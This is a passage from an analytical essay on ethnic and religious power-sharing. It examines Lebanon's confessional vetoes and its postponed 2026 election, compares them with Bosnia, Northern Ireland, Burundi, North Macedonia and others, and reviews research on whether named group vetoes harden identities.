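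A prime minister may also give way before anyone tests the rule. In October 2021 Hezbollah and Amal ministers refused to attend cabinet meetings until the judge investigating the Beirut port explosion was removed. Prime Minister Najib Mikati did not call another meeting for three months. No vote took place, so there is no formal record of a veto.

The speaker has a more direct way to block decisions. Deputies can vote only when the speaker calls a session, and only on what the speaker puts before them. Parliament also elects the president, and by established practice it needs two-thirds of its members, 86 of 128, present to begin. This means 43 deputies can prevent an election by staying away. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Final report* (2018) describes repeated deadlocks in the years before the 2018 election, with more than two years without a president and three extensions of parliament's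 term. The presidency was vacant again from October 2022 to January 2025.

### Confession in family law and the civil register

Fixed shares require the state to know each citizen's confession. Registrars normally enter a child under the father's confession. This also matters outside politics, because Lebanon has no general civil law of marriage, and the confessions' own laws and courts govern marriage, divorce and many other family matters. Couples who want a civil marriage usually travel abroad, often to Cyprus. The US State Department found that some members of officially unrecognised groups, including Baha'is and some Protestant groups, list themselves under recognised ones.

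In February 2009 Interior Minister Ziad Baroud instructed registrars to replace the confession of anyone who asked with a slash. He based this on freedom of belief. A decree from the French period, Decision 60, already allowed Lebanese to belong to no confession. Supporters hoped that many removals would push the state to write a civil family law for people without a confession, but it has not done so.

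Some later asked the courts to put their confession back. The Legal Agenda, a Lebanese legal research organisation, found seven such requests in the courts of Beirut and Jdaydeh in 2016 and 2017, and obtained six decisions. The applicants had run into problems with marriage, inheritance or government jobs. One had removed the entry to have a civil marriage in Lebanon, but the ministry then refused to register such marriages. Each applicant needed a document from the confession's religious authorities accepting their return.

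The judges granted all six requests, reasoning that the applicants had belonged to their confession all along and that the register was therefore inaccurate. The Legal Agenda objects that this treats a free decision as a clerical mistake. Six cases can't show how many people regret removing the entry, and people with no regrets would have no reason to go to court. But the judges' reasoning implies that a citizen can erase the entry without legally leaving the group.

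Mohamed Nasser, who had removed his confession in 2013, tried to run for a Shia parliamentary seat in Beirut in 2022. According to L’Orient Today's *Does a recent court decision smooth the way for sectless candidates*, the Interior Ministry rejected his papers on 15 March. He appealed to the State Shura Council, the highest administrative court, which ruled that removing a confession was not a ground for disqualification.

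But Nasser had also submitted a Shia religious authority's certificate that he was a Shia. The court relied on it and held that a candidate's papers must show that he belongs to the seat's confession. Nasser's lawyer had won the case, but another lawyer, Ayman Raad, called the ruling a step back. Baroud said that a candidate who refused to provide such proof could not run, because every seat is reserved for a confession.

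Article 7 of *Law 44/2017 on Election of the Members of the Parliament* (2017) doesn't mention religion and requires only that candidates be Lebanese, at least 25, on the voter register and in possession of their civil and political rights. However, every seat is allocated to a religious community, so a citizen who belongs to none of the listed communities has no seat to run for. Citizens without a confession can still vote, but the US State Department notes that Taif's guarantees of equal representation don't cover people who list no religion.

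### Why confessional seats have lasted

Under the constitution, these arrangements are temporary. Paragraph H of the preamble makes the abolition of political confessionalism a "basic national goal". Article 95 requires parliament to pursue it under a transitional plan and provides for a national committee, led by the president, to propose the steps. Article 24 keeps the confessional seats only until parliament passes a non-confessional electoral law. The senate promised at Taif would be created after parliament's first non-confessional election, and Article 22 limits its authority to major national issues. This limited role resembles the narrower upper-house veto that Florian Bieber wanted for Bosnia.

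More than three decades later, politicians have not set up the committee. Article 95 sets no deadline for finishing the work, and the first step depends on deputies who hold their seats under the system they are supposed to abolish. An electoral law also counts as a basic issue under Article 65, so a third of the cabinet plus one minister can stop the government from proposing one.

One explanation for the delay is that Christians fear Muslim majority rule. They would give up a guaranteed half of parliament with no assurance of what would follow. This explains well why Christian parties resist, and the cabinet rule helps them do so because Christians hold half the ministries. It explains less well why Sunni and Shia leaders have not pushed harder, even though their communities would gain seats overall.

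Their own interests may explain that. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), a US democracy organisation, argues that the system concentrates power in a few political and religious leaders. A leader who controls a confession's share of jobs and ministries has little reason to give it up and compete for voters without it. NDI adds that the divisions the system has created make united protest less likely. Still, in October 2019 huge crowds from every large confession demanded the removal of the whole political class. Saad Hariri resigned as prime minister, but the confessional seats remained.

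Nesr (2025) argues in *Consociationalism in Mid-Life Crisis* that where state institutions are weak, groups that feel threatened seek foreign patrons instead of compromising at home. Hezbollah's relationship with Iran is the clearest example. A party with its own army can lose a vote and still get its way, which gives other communities another reason to hold on to their guarantees.

Repeated wars have also played a part. *An Extension Under Fire* (Kayssi, 2026) observes that conflict and deadlock have stretched Lebanon's constitutional deadlines since the 1950s, and that the parliament elected in 1972 sat throughout the civil war. But Lebanon's leaders didn't begin the transition in the quieter years since 1990 either.

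The leaders' interests seem to explain the most, since they apply to every confession, but they are hard to separate from fear. A Maronite leader who defends the community's 34 seats is also defending their own party's seats, and probably believes in both causes.

### The cabinet of 2025 and the postponed election

Parliament elected Joseph Aoun, the army commander, as president in January 2025. Nawaf Salam, a judge and diplomat, formed a cabinet of 24 the following month. It had five Shia ministers, and Hezbollah and its allies were well short of the nine they needed for a blocking third. In August the cabinet asked the army for a plan to bring all weapons under state control, which meant disarming Hezbollah. Shia ministers walked out in protest, but the others went ahead, whereas Mikati had stopped calling meetings in a similar position four years earlier. The reading of the constitution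 had not changed since then, and the main reason for the different outcome was probably that Hezbollah had been badly weakened by its war with Israel in 2024.

Voters were due to elect a new parliament in May 2026. Hezbollah entered the regional war on 2 March, and Israeli bombardment displaced some 800,000 people within days. On 9 March deputies voted 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to extend their own term by two years. According to Outlook India's *Lebanon Extends Parliament Term by Two Years*, the president, prime minister and speaker had agreed on the extension beforehand.

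Hardly anyone thought that Lebanon could vote in May. The three main Christian parties accepted a delay but wanted one shorter than two years, and deputies suggested two, four or six months. Free Patriotic Movement leader Gebran Bassil offered a year as a compromise. Berri put only the two-year extension to a vote. Opponents called it illegal and politically motivated (L'Orient Today, 2026), but the Constitutional Council unanimously rejected their appeals on 7 April (International IDEA, *Lebanon*, 2026).

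Kayssi describes an argument for the extension based on the division of offices. If parliament's term had run out, the speaker's post would have been vacant. If Salam's government had then collapsed, the Sunni prime minister would have stayed on only as a caretaker, leaving the Maronite president as the only leader with full powers in the middle of a war. A missed election would therefore have upset the balance between confessions and left the country without a parliament.

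By October 2026 a parliamentary subcommittee was again discussing changes to the electoral law. Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026) counted ten proposals, including some on constituencies and voting by Lebanese abroad. Tayyar's *الانتخابات... تمديد جديد في الأفق*, which took its item from the newspaper Ad-Diyar, listed a senate among the ideas under discussion. Ad-Diyar's unnamed political sources thought that politicians could use their disagreements as an excuse for another delay, but anonymous speculation is weak evidence of a plan. Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030* (2026) found talk of an extension to 2030 but no decision or agreement on one. Creating the senate while the lower house keeps its confessional seats would reverse the order in Article 22 and add a second confessional chamber.

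### Written and unwritten vetoes compared

*The Comparative Effect of Minority Vetoes on Shared Governance* (Abdel-Fattah, 2010), an undergraduate thesis, compares Bosnia's written vetoes with Lebanon's informal ones to examine whether writing a veto down helps. Its hypothesis is that the more formal a veto is, the harder it will be for parties from different communities to cooperate in parliament.

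The idea is plausible, since a party with a guaranteed veto has less need to build alliances. Hezbollah needed Christian partners to reach eleven ministers, whereas four Serb delegates in Bosnia's upper house need no partners. But two countries are too few to settle the question. Bosnia has a High Representative who can impose laws, and Lebanon has an armed party that no government has controlled. Either could affect cooperation more than the wording of a veto. Looking only at parliament would also miss much of the blocking in Lebanon, which happens in the cabinet or the speaker's office.

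Lebanon's record offers little evidence that informal vetoes make a country easier to govern. Its parties twice left the presidency empty for more than two years. But informal vetoes can change without a constitutional amendment. The opposition gained a blocking third in the cabinet in 2008, and Hezbollah and its allies did not have one in 2025. Bosnia's politicians cannot drop entity voting so easily, even when most of them dislike the results.

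That flexibility helps groups that are already strong the most. In March 2026 the three main Christian parties together could not get a shorter extension onto the agenda. Christian deputies were divided, since Muslims hold only 64 seats and at least 12 Christians must have voted for the two-year extension. But in Bosnia, a people's delegates can invoke the vital interest veto even when they are divided, and they would at least get a hearing. The Lebanese parties had no such procedure, while the speaker could decide what parliament voted on.

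Unwritten vetoes are also much harder to count. Researchers could count 156 blocked laws in Bosnia because members had voted on them and the minutes showed which entity's votes were missing. When the speaker of Lebanon's parliament leaves a bill off the agenda or the prime minister cancels a meeting, there is no vote to record. A comparison based on rejected bills would make Lebanon look more cooperative than it is.

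## Groups named in the constitution and groups that form themselves

Bosnia and Lebanon both have predetermined systems. Lijphart calls the alternative self-determination, though not in the sense of a nation's right to its own state. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary call the two types corporate and liberal. *The two faces of power-sharing* (Juon and Bochsler, 2022) quotes their definitions. A corporate system accommodates groups by "ascriptive criteria", which are traits usually acquired at birth, such as ethnicity or religion. A liberal system rewards "whatever salient political identities emerge in democratic elections". Those identities may be ethnic, may divide an ethnic group, or may cut across several.

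During its transition from apartheid, South Africa used a liberal rule that entitled every party above a 5 percent threshold to cabinet posts. The white-led National Party and the mainly Zulu Inkatha Freedom Party both joined Nelson Mandela's government in 1994, although the rule mentioned neither whites nor Zulus. A corporate rule would have reserved posts for each group.

### Why Lijphart prefers self-determination

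Self-determination spares the drafters of a constitution from deciding which groups to recognise and who belongs to each. They are likely to get these decisions wrong, and recognising some groups offends those left out. The 1960 constitution of Cyprus recognised a Greek and a Turkish community, and the island's Armenians, Maronites and Latin Catholics had to join one or the other.

With self-determination, the drafters also don't have to set each group's share. Lebanon's six-to-five ratio lasted until 1989, whereas proportional elections adjust the shares at every vote. Lijphart also values self-determination because it lets people who dislike ethnic politics found their own party and win seats on the same terms as everyone else.

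He judges that Malaysia's flexible governing coalition of ethnic parties worked much better than the rigid systems of Lebanon and Cyprus. The comparison covers only three countries, and Malaysia is an imperfect example because its constitution protects a "special position" for Malays by name.

Lijphart concedes that self-determination can't give a small minority more than its proportional share. Turkish Cypriots made up about 18 percent of the population in 1960, and the constitution gave them 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives. Proportional elections would have given them about nine. To give them the other six, the drafters had to name the group in the constitution.

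*Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* proposes a possible partial solution in electoral rules that favour small groups without naming them, including a cap on seats. Suppose three parties win 70, 20 and 10 percent of the vote for a parliament of 100, and no party may hold more than 55 seats. The largest party gives up 15 seats, and if the other two divide these in proportion to their votes, they end up with 30 and 15. But the large party could split into two lists to escape the cap. The extra seats would also go to any small party, including one that represents no vulnerable community.

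### One vote in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland falls between the two types, because the rules name the groups but politicians choose which one they belong to. Each of the Assembly's 90 members registers as a unionist, a nationalist or an Other, and voters don't have to declare a group.

Some decisions need cross-community support, which a motion can get in two ways. Parallel consent requires a majority of all votes cast, of unionist votes, and of nationalist votes. A weighted majority requires 60 percent of all votes cast, but only 40 percent of the votes in each of those two groups. Neither test has a separate requirement for Others.

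The 2022 election returned 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 Others. If all 90 members vote, a weighted majority requires 54 votes, including at least 15 from unionists and 14 from nationalists. If every nationalist, every Other and 14 unionists support a bill, it gets 67 votes, or 74 percent, but fails because it is one unionist vote short. A bill that every unionist and nationalist supports passes by 72 to 18 even if all the Others oppose it.

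The Others' votes do count towards the total. A bill backed by 35 nationalists and 18 unionists has 53 votes, and a single Other can supply the 54th. But the Others' votes would count for more under another label. If two of the 18 Others had registered as unionists, the first bill would have passed with the same 67 supporters, since 16 of 39 unionists is 41 percent.

In November 2001, about 70 percent of the members voting in the Northern Ireland Assembly wanted David Trimble as First Minister, but he fell just short of the majority he also needed among unionists. A few days later, three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither bloc, relabelled themselves as unionists and he won. Since 2006, members have been able to change their label during a term only if they change party.

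This matters more as more people in Northern Ireland identify as neither unionist nor nationalist. Yet most of the changes parties proposed in 2026 concern a different problem. The largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party can each stop the Executive, Northern Ireland's government, from forming by refusing to nominate a First Minister or deputy First Minister. The Democratic Unionist Party did this for almost two years from 2022.

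Slugger O'Toole's *Wargaming the Assembly* (2026) reported in August that four of the five main parties had drafted reforms. *Sinn Féin’s plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they’re being ignored* (Emerson, 2026) describes the proposal from Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, as opt-out power-sharing. A smaller party could replace a larger one that refused to serve. The SDLP, a smaller nationalist party in opposition, published a plan with a similar rule in November. According to 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026), the plan would also remove some of the Executive's vetoes at once, and consider voluntary coalitions and less reliance on labels only later.

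The immediate changes would make it harder for one party to bring down the government, but they would not change the arithmetic of the 67 votes. Alliance has the most to gain from changing that arithmetic, but it is losing the strength to demand it. It was in sixth place, at 10 percent, in the poll that Slugger O'Toole discussed. Emerson (2026), in *Everyone was delighted with Simon Harris’s unity plan*, argues that unionists and nationalists agree that Alliance is in their way. That is a columnist's opinion, though the voting rules do give both blocs a reason to see Alliance that way.

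### Language, descent and thresholds

In South Tyrol, ordinary residents as well as politicians have to place themselves in a group. After Alex Langer and other objectors protested, the authorities let people declare that they belonged to none of the three language groups, German, Italian and Ladin. But anyone who does so must still affiliate with one of the three to compete for a public post under the quotas or to stand for local office. People can change groups, but the change takes effect only after a waiting period, which makes it harder to switch just to get a particular job.

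Belgium sorts members of parliament into language groups without asking voters which community they belong to. Constituency determines a member's group, except in Brussels, where members join the group whose language they use first when they take the oath. A German speaker elected in the French-speaking province of Liège therefore counts as a member of the French group. Three-quarters of a language group can sign to trigger the "alarm bell", which delays a bill without vetoing it and gives the government thirty days to respond. French-speaking deputies used it in 2010 against a bill to split an electoral district around Brussels.

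In Burundi, group membership goes by descent. By the usual estimate, 85 percent of the population is Hutu, 14 percent Tutsi and 1 percent Twa. The 2005 constitution, adopted after a long civil war, divides the seats in the National Assembly 60 to 40 between Hutu and Tutsi (King and Samii 2017, *Minorities and mistrust*). The same proportions limit each group's share of ministers. The Tutsi thus have almost three times as many seats as their share of the population would give them. Lijphart admits that self-determination can't provide this kind of guarantee.

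Laws also needed a two-thirds majority at first, so the Tutsi deputies could have blocked any of them by voting together. They were unlikely to do so, because the constitution made parties mix Hutu and Tutsi candidates on their lists, and many Tutsi deputies sat for mainly Hutu parties. A new constitution in 2018 kept the quotas but let ordinary laws pass by a simple majority, which removed the possible veto.

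The 2018 constitution also gave the Senate five years to evaluate the quotas and decide whether to end them. Senators began the review in 2023, and the quotas still applied in the 2025 election. The ruling party, which grew out of the largest Hutu rebel movement, won all 100 directly elected seats, so it supplied the Tutsi deputies as well as the Hutu ones. Members of a group can hold seats guaranteed by a quota and still not be free to oppose the government.

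North Macedonia gives its main veto to "communities not in the majority" rather than to a named group. Under the Ohrid agreement of 2001, which ended a conflict between the state and Albanian insurgents, laws on matters such as culture, education and the use of languages need a double majority, meaning a majority of all members of parliament voting and a majority of those voting who say they belong to such communities. Suppose 100 members vote and 30 of them belong to these communities, 24 of them Albanian. A bill needs 51 votes in all, including 16 of the 30. The Albanian members can supply those 16 alone, or block the bill alone. The six Turkish, Serb or Roma members can do neither, although the same rule applies to them.

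### Three choices inside one distinction

These cases are hard to classify because drafters who choose between predetermination and self-determination are making three choices at once: whether to list the groups, how a person comes to belong to one, and how the list can change.

| Place | Groups in the rules | How a person joins one | How the groups can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | Three constituent peoples, and Others | Own declaration | Constitutional amendment |
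| Lebanon | Eleven confessions with seats | Usually the father's confession | New electoral law, within equal Christian and Muslim halves |
| Northern Ireland | Unionists and nationalists, and Others | Assembly member's choice | Act of the UK parliament |
| South Tyrol | German, Italian and Ladin speakers | Resident's declaration or affiliation | Change to the autonomy statute |
| Belgium | Dutch and French language groups | Constituency, or language of the oath | Constitutional amendment |
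| Burundi | Hutu, Tutsi and Twa | Descent | Constitutional amendment, after the Senate's review |
| North Macedonia | "Communities not in the majority" | Member's own statement | With the population, for the double majority |

Letting people choose their group answers the complaint that the state forces an identity on them, but it doesn't help much if one choice carries less power, as "Other" does in Northern Ireland. Politicians can also come under pressure to change a label they chose, which doesn't happen with an inherited one. The three Alliance members had to call themselves unionists to get the result they wanted.

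The last column of the table is the most relevant to whether a list can outlive the conflict that produced it. A list is hard to change if the groups on it must agree, as in Lebanon, but the groups that meet a threshold can change without anyone's agreement. For example, North Macedonia makes a language official if at least 20 percent of citizens speak it. Only Albanian qualifies, but another language would too if it reached that share.

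The preamble to the same country's constitution also contains an ordinary list of groups, which politicians have found much harder to alter. In 2022 the European Union made adding Bulgarians to the constitution a condition for the next stage of membership talks. The government that took office in 2024 refused to add them on those terms. The few words in dispute would not give Bulgarians a veto.

Groups can divide up government offices even when the constitution doesn't name them. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, contrasts Lebanon's corporate system with the liberal one that Iraq's 2005 constitution established. But by custom Iraq's president is a Kurd, its prime minister a Shia Arab and the speaker of its parliament a Sunni Arab. Dodge (2020) argues in *Iraq’s informal consociationalism and its problems* that such unwritten rules govern how governments form and have led to exclusion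 and corruption. The Toda Peace Institute's *Iraq’s Precarious Political System* calls the system highly resistant to change.

Scholars disagree about the lesson. *Iraq’s Constitution of 2005* traces some of the country's troubles to power-sharing that was both liberal and temporary, and so gave nobody a lasting guarantee at national level. *The False Promise of Liberal Consociations* argues more broadly that scholars have overstated the advantages of the liberal type and exaggerated the faults of the corporate one. Iraq had just been through an invasion and soon fell into civil war, so its record is weak evidence against any constitutional design. It does show that politicians can introduce fixed shares in practice even when the constitution contains none.

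### What comparisons across many countries have found

Juon and Bochsler tested corporate and liberal power-sharing using data on 138 ethnically diverse countries from 1945 to 2016. They gave each country's constitutional rules a separate score from 0 to 1 for each type. Quotas and vetoes for particular groups raise the corporate score, while proportional elections, low thresholds for joining the cabinet and large majorities for passing laws raise the liberal one. A country can score high on both, as Burundi did.

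| Country | Years | Corporate score | Liberal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1993–2016 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Burundi | 2004–2016 | 0.93 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1995–2016 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland | 1999–2016 | 0.56 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Lebanon | 1945–2016 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.14–0.16 |
| Nigeria | 1999–2016 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.45 |
| South Africa | 1993–1995 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Iraq | 2005–2009 | 0 | 0.78–0.79 |

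The researchers then compared each country with itself over time, to rule out lasting differences between countries, and controlled for factors such as income and recent war. They used two measures of democracy, both also scaled from 0 to 1, the first of which covers only how free and fair elections are. When a country's liberal score rose by 0.1, its democracy score rose by about 0.10 on the first measure and by 0.08 on the second. The same rise in the corporate score went with a fall of 0.03 on the first and no clear change on the second. Liberal rules seemed slightly less effective in the years after a conflict, but they kept most of their advantage.

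The gap between the two types is the most reliable finding. It held when the researchers dropped proportional elections from the scores, lagged the explanatory variables by up to ten years, and matched similar countries. The harm from corporate rules is much less certain. It became statistically insignificant in a test of changes in democracy instead of levels, and in the matching test the estimate turned positive on one of the two measures. Countries also tend to adopt corporate rules when their prospects are worst, which could make the rules look more harmful than they are. Belgium, which has the highest corporate score in the table, is a stable democracy.

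A country can also become more democratic without its democracy improving in every respect. In *Powersharing and the quality of democracy*, which covers 70 countries, the same two researchers found that power-sharing favours some democratic actors and processes and gives less weight to others.

The corporate type does better on peace, at least for the groups it names. Juon (2020), in *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity*, compared ethnic groups instead of whole countries. Governments mostly offer corporate guarantees to the groups already most likely to fight, and groups with guarantees did at first appear more likely to take part in civil wars. To separate the effect of the guarantees from this selection, Juon used differences in power-sharing dating from colonial rule. This analysis suggested that the guarantees lower the risk. In surveys, members of groups with a guaranteed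 place in central government were also less likely to say their group suffered discrimination. Liberal rules had no strong effect on either resentment or war.

The guarantees had drawbacks for everyone else. Members of formerly ruling groups felt more resentful where the constitution limited their group's dominance, and in sub-Saharan Africa officers from such groups were more likely to attempt coups. Minorities left off the list also felt more resentful, and were less likely to have a place in government than minorities in countries with no power-sharing. Juon found some sign that these unnamed minorities were more likely to rebel, but it was not statistically significant, and such rebellions were very rare. Many of these groups, like the Roma in Bosnia, are too small and scattered to fight.

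That result is awkward for anyone who judges these systems by whether they keep the peace. Agarin observes in *Minorities in Consociational Power-Sharing* that they include groups to stop violence and prevent any one group from ruling alone. A minority that threatens nobody has little to bargain with, so its exclusion may never show up in war statistics. Wise (2018) points out in *Setting Aside the “Others”* that giving a national minority its own territory can in turn exclude the smaller minorities who live there.

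Naming groups also encourages them to compare what each received. In *Inclusion, Recognition, and Inter-Group Comparisons* (2023), Juon argues that explicit guarantees reduce grievances the most but make these comparisons matter more. Naming a small group and reserving one seat for it might therefore satisfy it less than drafters expect if other groups have twenty.

Juon's surveys found mixed evidence on whether corporate rules strengthen ethnic identities over time. People whose groups had long held guaranteed shares of central government were somewhat more likely to put their ethnic identity before their national one. This link disappeared when Juon measured how much of each person's own life had passed under such rules. The pattern was reversed for long-standing ethnic territories.

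### Would the parties sign without being named?

Defenders of named groups often reply that the liberal alternative is not really available. McCulloch, a political scientist sympathetic to liberal consociation, grants much of this argument. Negotiators usually draft these settlements when identities are at their most divisive, and a group that has just been at war is unlikely to accept anything less than a guaranteed share of power.

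McCulloch cites research that found that parties to a conflict are 38 percent more likely to agree to a deal if it includes power-sharing. But that figure is for power-sharing in general, and a deal can share power without naming the groups.

King and Samii test this more directly, using 86 constitutions, amendments and comprehensive settlements that countries adopted during or just after violent conflict between 1990 and 2012. Only 37 (43 percent) named several ethnic groups. All eleven European cases did, including those in the Balkans and Northern Ireland, compared with seven of 40 in sub-Saharan Africa. The rate was similar for peace settlements and constitutions, so the low total isn't simply due to constitutions that a winning side wrote alone.

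Even the 43 percent overstates how often groups get what Bosnia's peoples have, because a document counted if it named the groups that make up the population, whether or not it gave them seats or a veto. But the sample includes only successful deals, so it omits any negotiations that collapsed because one side refused to sign without being named. Some of the conflicts were also not ethnic, so perhaps nobody in them wanted ethnic guarantees.

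The study also found that the document named groups 60 percent of the time when the head of state came from the country's largest group, compared with 24 percent when the head of state came from a smaller one. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between the cases, which casts doubt on the assumption that minorities are the ones who insist on naming groups. Their explanation is that naming reassures opponents but also makes it easier to mobilise people by ethnicity, which favours the largest group. A leader from that group benefits from both effects, while a minority leader has to weigh the reassurance against the advantage naming gives the largest group.

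Rwanda and Burundi have nearly the same ethnic make-up and fit this pattern. Rwanda's Tutsi-led government adopted a constitution in 2003 that promised to eradicate ethnic divisions, and critics say that its silence about ethnicity hides Tutsi dominance. Burundi's 1992 constitution, introduced by a Tutsi president, contained no quotas, but the country adopted them in 2005 under a Hutu president. The theory assumes that the head of state decides, but in Burundi the largest rebel group had at least as much influence.

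The reply holds for Europe's recent wars, and probably for Dayton, but it is not a general rule. It also assumes that a wary group would trust no guarantee except a name. In North Macedonia, negotiators set the language threshold at 20 percent when Albanians made up about 23 percent of the population in the latest census, so Albanian leaders could see that their community would qualify. This guarantee was almost as firm as a name, but it will lapse if the Albanian share of the population falls below 20 percent.

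## Whether named vetoes freeze identities

North Macedonia's language guarantee could lapse as the population changes, but Bosnia's constitution will go on naming Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs however Bosnians come to see themselves. Critics who say that named vetoes freeze identities usually mean more than this. Their charge combines four claims:

- **The list stays fixed.** The law names the same groups after the population has changed.
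- **People stop moving.** Fewer citizens switch from one category to another or leave the categories altogether.
- **The categories stay dominant.** Parties and elections keep following the named divisions instead of class, region or ideology.
- **Nobody can repeal the rule.** The groups that benefit from a veto use it, or their other powers, to stop its abolition.

A rule can name groups without freezing people's identities. Northern Ireland's rules have named unionists and nationalists since 1998, yet many people there have stopped calling themselves either. According to Stojanović, a census declaration in South Tyrol used to bind a resident for ten years, so the law itself slowed movement between groups. But a rule can also speed up movement if people change category to claim a benefit.

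Readers can check in a constitution whether the list of groups is fixed and who can block its repeal. Finding out whether people move between groups, and whether the categories dominate politics, requires evidence about behaviour. These questions are also harder to answer, because ossification means that identities have hardened more than they would have without the rule.

### How naming is supposed to harden a group

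Each step in the usual argument that named vetoes freeze identities is plausible but has a serious problem. According to this argument, when a rule reserves offices and vetoes for certain groups, politicians need to belong to one of those groups and will compete for support inside it. Citizens then get jobs and services through the winners. People who organise around another identity gain no power, and the winners block reform.

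Both countries reserve many offices for members of particular ethnic or religious groups. Only a Serb can sit in the Serb caucus of Bosnia's upper house, and by custom only a Maronite becomes president of Lebanon. But Bosnia's entity voting gives a veto to each territory's representatives, whatever their ethnicity, and any eleven ministers in a Lebanese cabinet of thirty can use the blocking third. Deleting every ethnic and religious name from the two constitutions would leave both vetoes in place. Tying the veto to territory instead of ethnicity may make little difference in Bosnia, since Serbs hold nearly all of Republika Srpska's seats. The lack of a named group matters more in Lebanon, where Hezbollah needed Christian allies to reach eleven.

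The next step in the argument, that politicians compete only within their own category, fits Lebanon less well than one might expect. Bogaards recalls that Donald Horowitz, usually a critic of consociation, in 1985 praised the country's old electoral system for rewarding competition within groups and cooperation between them. Voters had as many votes as their district had seats. In a district with three Maronite and two Shia seats, the three Maronites with the most votes won, whichever group their voters belonged to. A Maronite candidate therefore ran against other Maronites but could win with Shia votes.

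Whether candidates needed votes from other communities depended on the district. Where nearly everyone was Maronite, candidates could ignore other voters. Since 2018 Lebanon has used proportional lists, and each voter can mark only one preferred candidate, which gives candidates more reason to concentrate on their own community.

Winning a reserved seat can even require outside support. The Swiss canton of Bern reserves one seat in its government for a French speaker from the Bernese Jura, a small region of the canton. The seat goes to the candidate with the highest geometric mean of two vote shares (the square root of their product), one from the region and one from the whole canton. A candidate with 70 percent in the region and 10 percent in the canton would score about 26 and lose to one with 40 and 30 percent, who would score about 35. Bogaards notes that Daniel Bochsler has proposed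 the same method for Bosnia's presidency and parliament.

Bosnian voters already cross group lines in one contest, the presidential election. Voters in the Federation can vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member of the presidency, and Željko Komšić has won the Croat seat four times, largely with Bosniak votes. But the largest Croat party believes Croats have lost their seat this way and wants rules to prevent it. Cross-group voting can therefore increase the demand for stricter categories.

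Observers of Lebanon strongly support the claim about jobs and services. Political scientist Bassel Salloukh, quoted in Religion Unplugged's *Protests in Lebanon are testing unity among faiths and sects* (2019), said that sectarian identity governs access to state institutions, resources and contracts, so "people end up mobilizing along sectarian lines because it makes sense". However, Cammett and Issar point out in *Bricks and Mortar Clientelism* that religious organisations that provide welfare may also serve people outside their own confession.

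An experiment casts more doubt on the idea that patronage explains voters' loyalty. In late 2017 Cammett, Kruszewska and Atallah asked 2,400 Lebanese to choose between two imaginary candidates whose characteristics varied at random (*What Lebanon's elections can teach us about the importance of religion*). Respondents were about 10 percent more likely to choose a candidate from their own religious community. Offering jobs to a voter's family raised support by only 4 percent, paying for medical treatment raised it by 2 percent, and cash and food baskets had no effect.

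Voters might still have favoured candidates from their own community because they expected more help from them. The researchers at first found some evidence that benefits were more attractive from a candidate of the same community. But their later journal article, *Coethnicity Beyond Clientelism* (Cammett, Kruszewska-Eduardo and colleagues, 2021), reports that shared community made no significant difference to how voters saw candidates who offered patronage. Shared community influenced voters more than party or programme did. People who felt close to their group, or had little trust in state institutions, were the most likely to vote for candidates from their own community.

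These results weaken the economic explanation but not the claim that the categories dominate. Voters may want security and belonging, which a guaranteed seat could also provide. But choosing between imaginary candidates has no consequences, and a family that needs a job from a party may behave differently in a real election. The respondents had also lived under the confessional system all their lives, so the experiment can't show how they would have chosen without it.

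Even defenders of power-sharing partly accept the next step in the argument, that identities other than the named ones bring no power. Stojanović quotes John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary's observation that Northern Ireland's rules give voters an incentive to choose unionists or nationalists, because those members are more likely to decide a vote. This incentive affects only voters who think about it, and most people probably choose a party without calculating its influence on a cross-community vote. A party outside the blocs can also attract voters in other ways. In Lebanon, about a dozen candidates linked to the protest movement won seats in 2022, though each had to stand for a seat reserved for a particular confession.

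The last step, that the winners block reform, has the clearest basis in law. Amending Bosnia's constitution takes two-thirds of the votes cast in the lower house, and members can also use entity voting against an amendment. In Lebanon, the transition that Article 95 requires depends on deputies who hold confessional seats.

Yet veto holders are not always the ones who block reform. In April 2006 Bosnia's lower house voted on amendments that would have reduced the powers of the House of Peoples, and the main Serb parties supported them. The amendments won 26 votes, two short of the 28 they needed, partly because the Bosniak politician Haris Silajdžić and his party wanted to go further and objected that the amendments left entity voting in place. Entity voting was the Serb parties' strongest veto, so their support for the amendments doesn't show that they would have given it up.

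Ordinary members of a favoured group may also care less about its guarantees than its leaders do. The961's *The Majority Of Lebanese Of All Religions Want A Secular State* reports on an Arab Barometer survey of 1,000 Lebanese after the Beirut port explosion of 2020. Fifty-six percent chose a civil or secular system, as did 72 percent of Christians, who would lose their guaranteed half of parliament. Only 46 percent of Sunnis agreed, which contradicts the article's title. "Civil" can mean several things in Lebanon, and some Christians may have been thinking of protection from religious law rather than giving up seats.

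Reform can also stall when everyone claims to want it. According to Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* (2026), the Shia cleric Ahmad Kabalan was calling in late November 2026 for a chamber elected outside the confessional system. Another Shia cleric, Ali al-Khatib, emphasised Israeli withdrawal, and the Maronite politician Michel Moawad wanted existing decisions applied. All three could appeal to the Taif agreement, but they disagreed about which part should come first.

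### Do identities follow institutions?

Named vetoes can freeze identities only if institutions influence identities, as constructivist scholars argue they do. In their view, ethnic groups have histories, and politicians, officials and ordinary people can change both a group's boundaries and how much the group matters.

Posner (2004), in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, tested part of this idea on the border between Zambia and Malawi. Colonial administrators drew the border in 1891 without regard to who lived there, and it split two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas. In 2001 Posner's team interviewed 180 people in four villages, one Chewa and one Tumbuka on each side. The paired villages were less than 15 kilometres apart and had similar farming and road access.

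People on both sides described the same cultural differences. A Tumbuka family, for instance, asks a daughter's suitor for seven cows, while a Chewa family asks for a chicken. But Malawians attached much more importance to the division:

| Respondents who said that | Zambia | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| They would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group | 24% | 45% |
| Others in their area would not vote for one | 21% | 61% |
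| They would not marry someone from the other group | 24% | 55% |
| People in their community frowned on such marriages | 6% | 38% |

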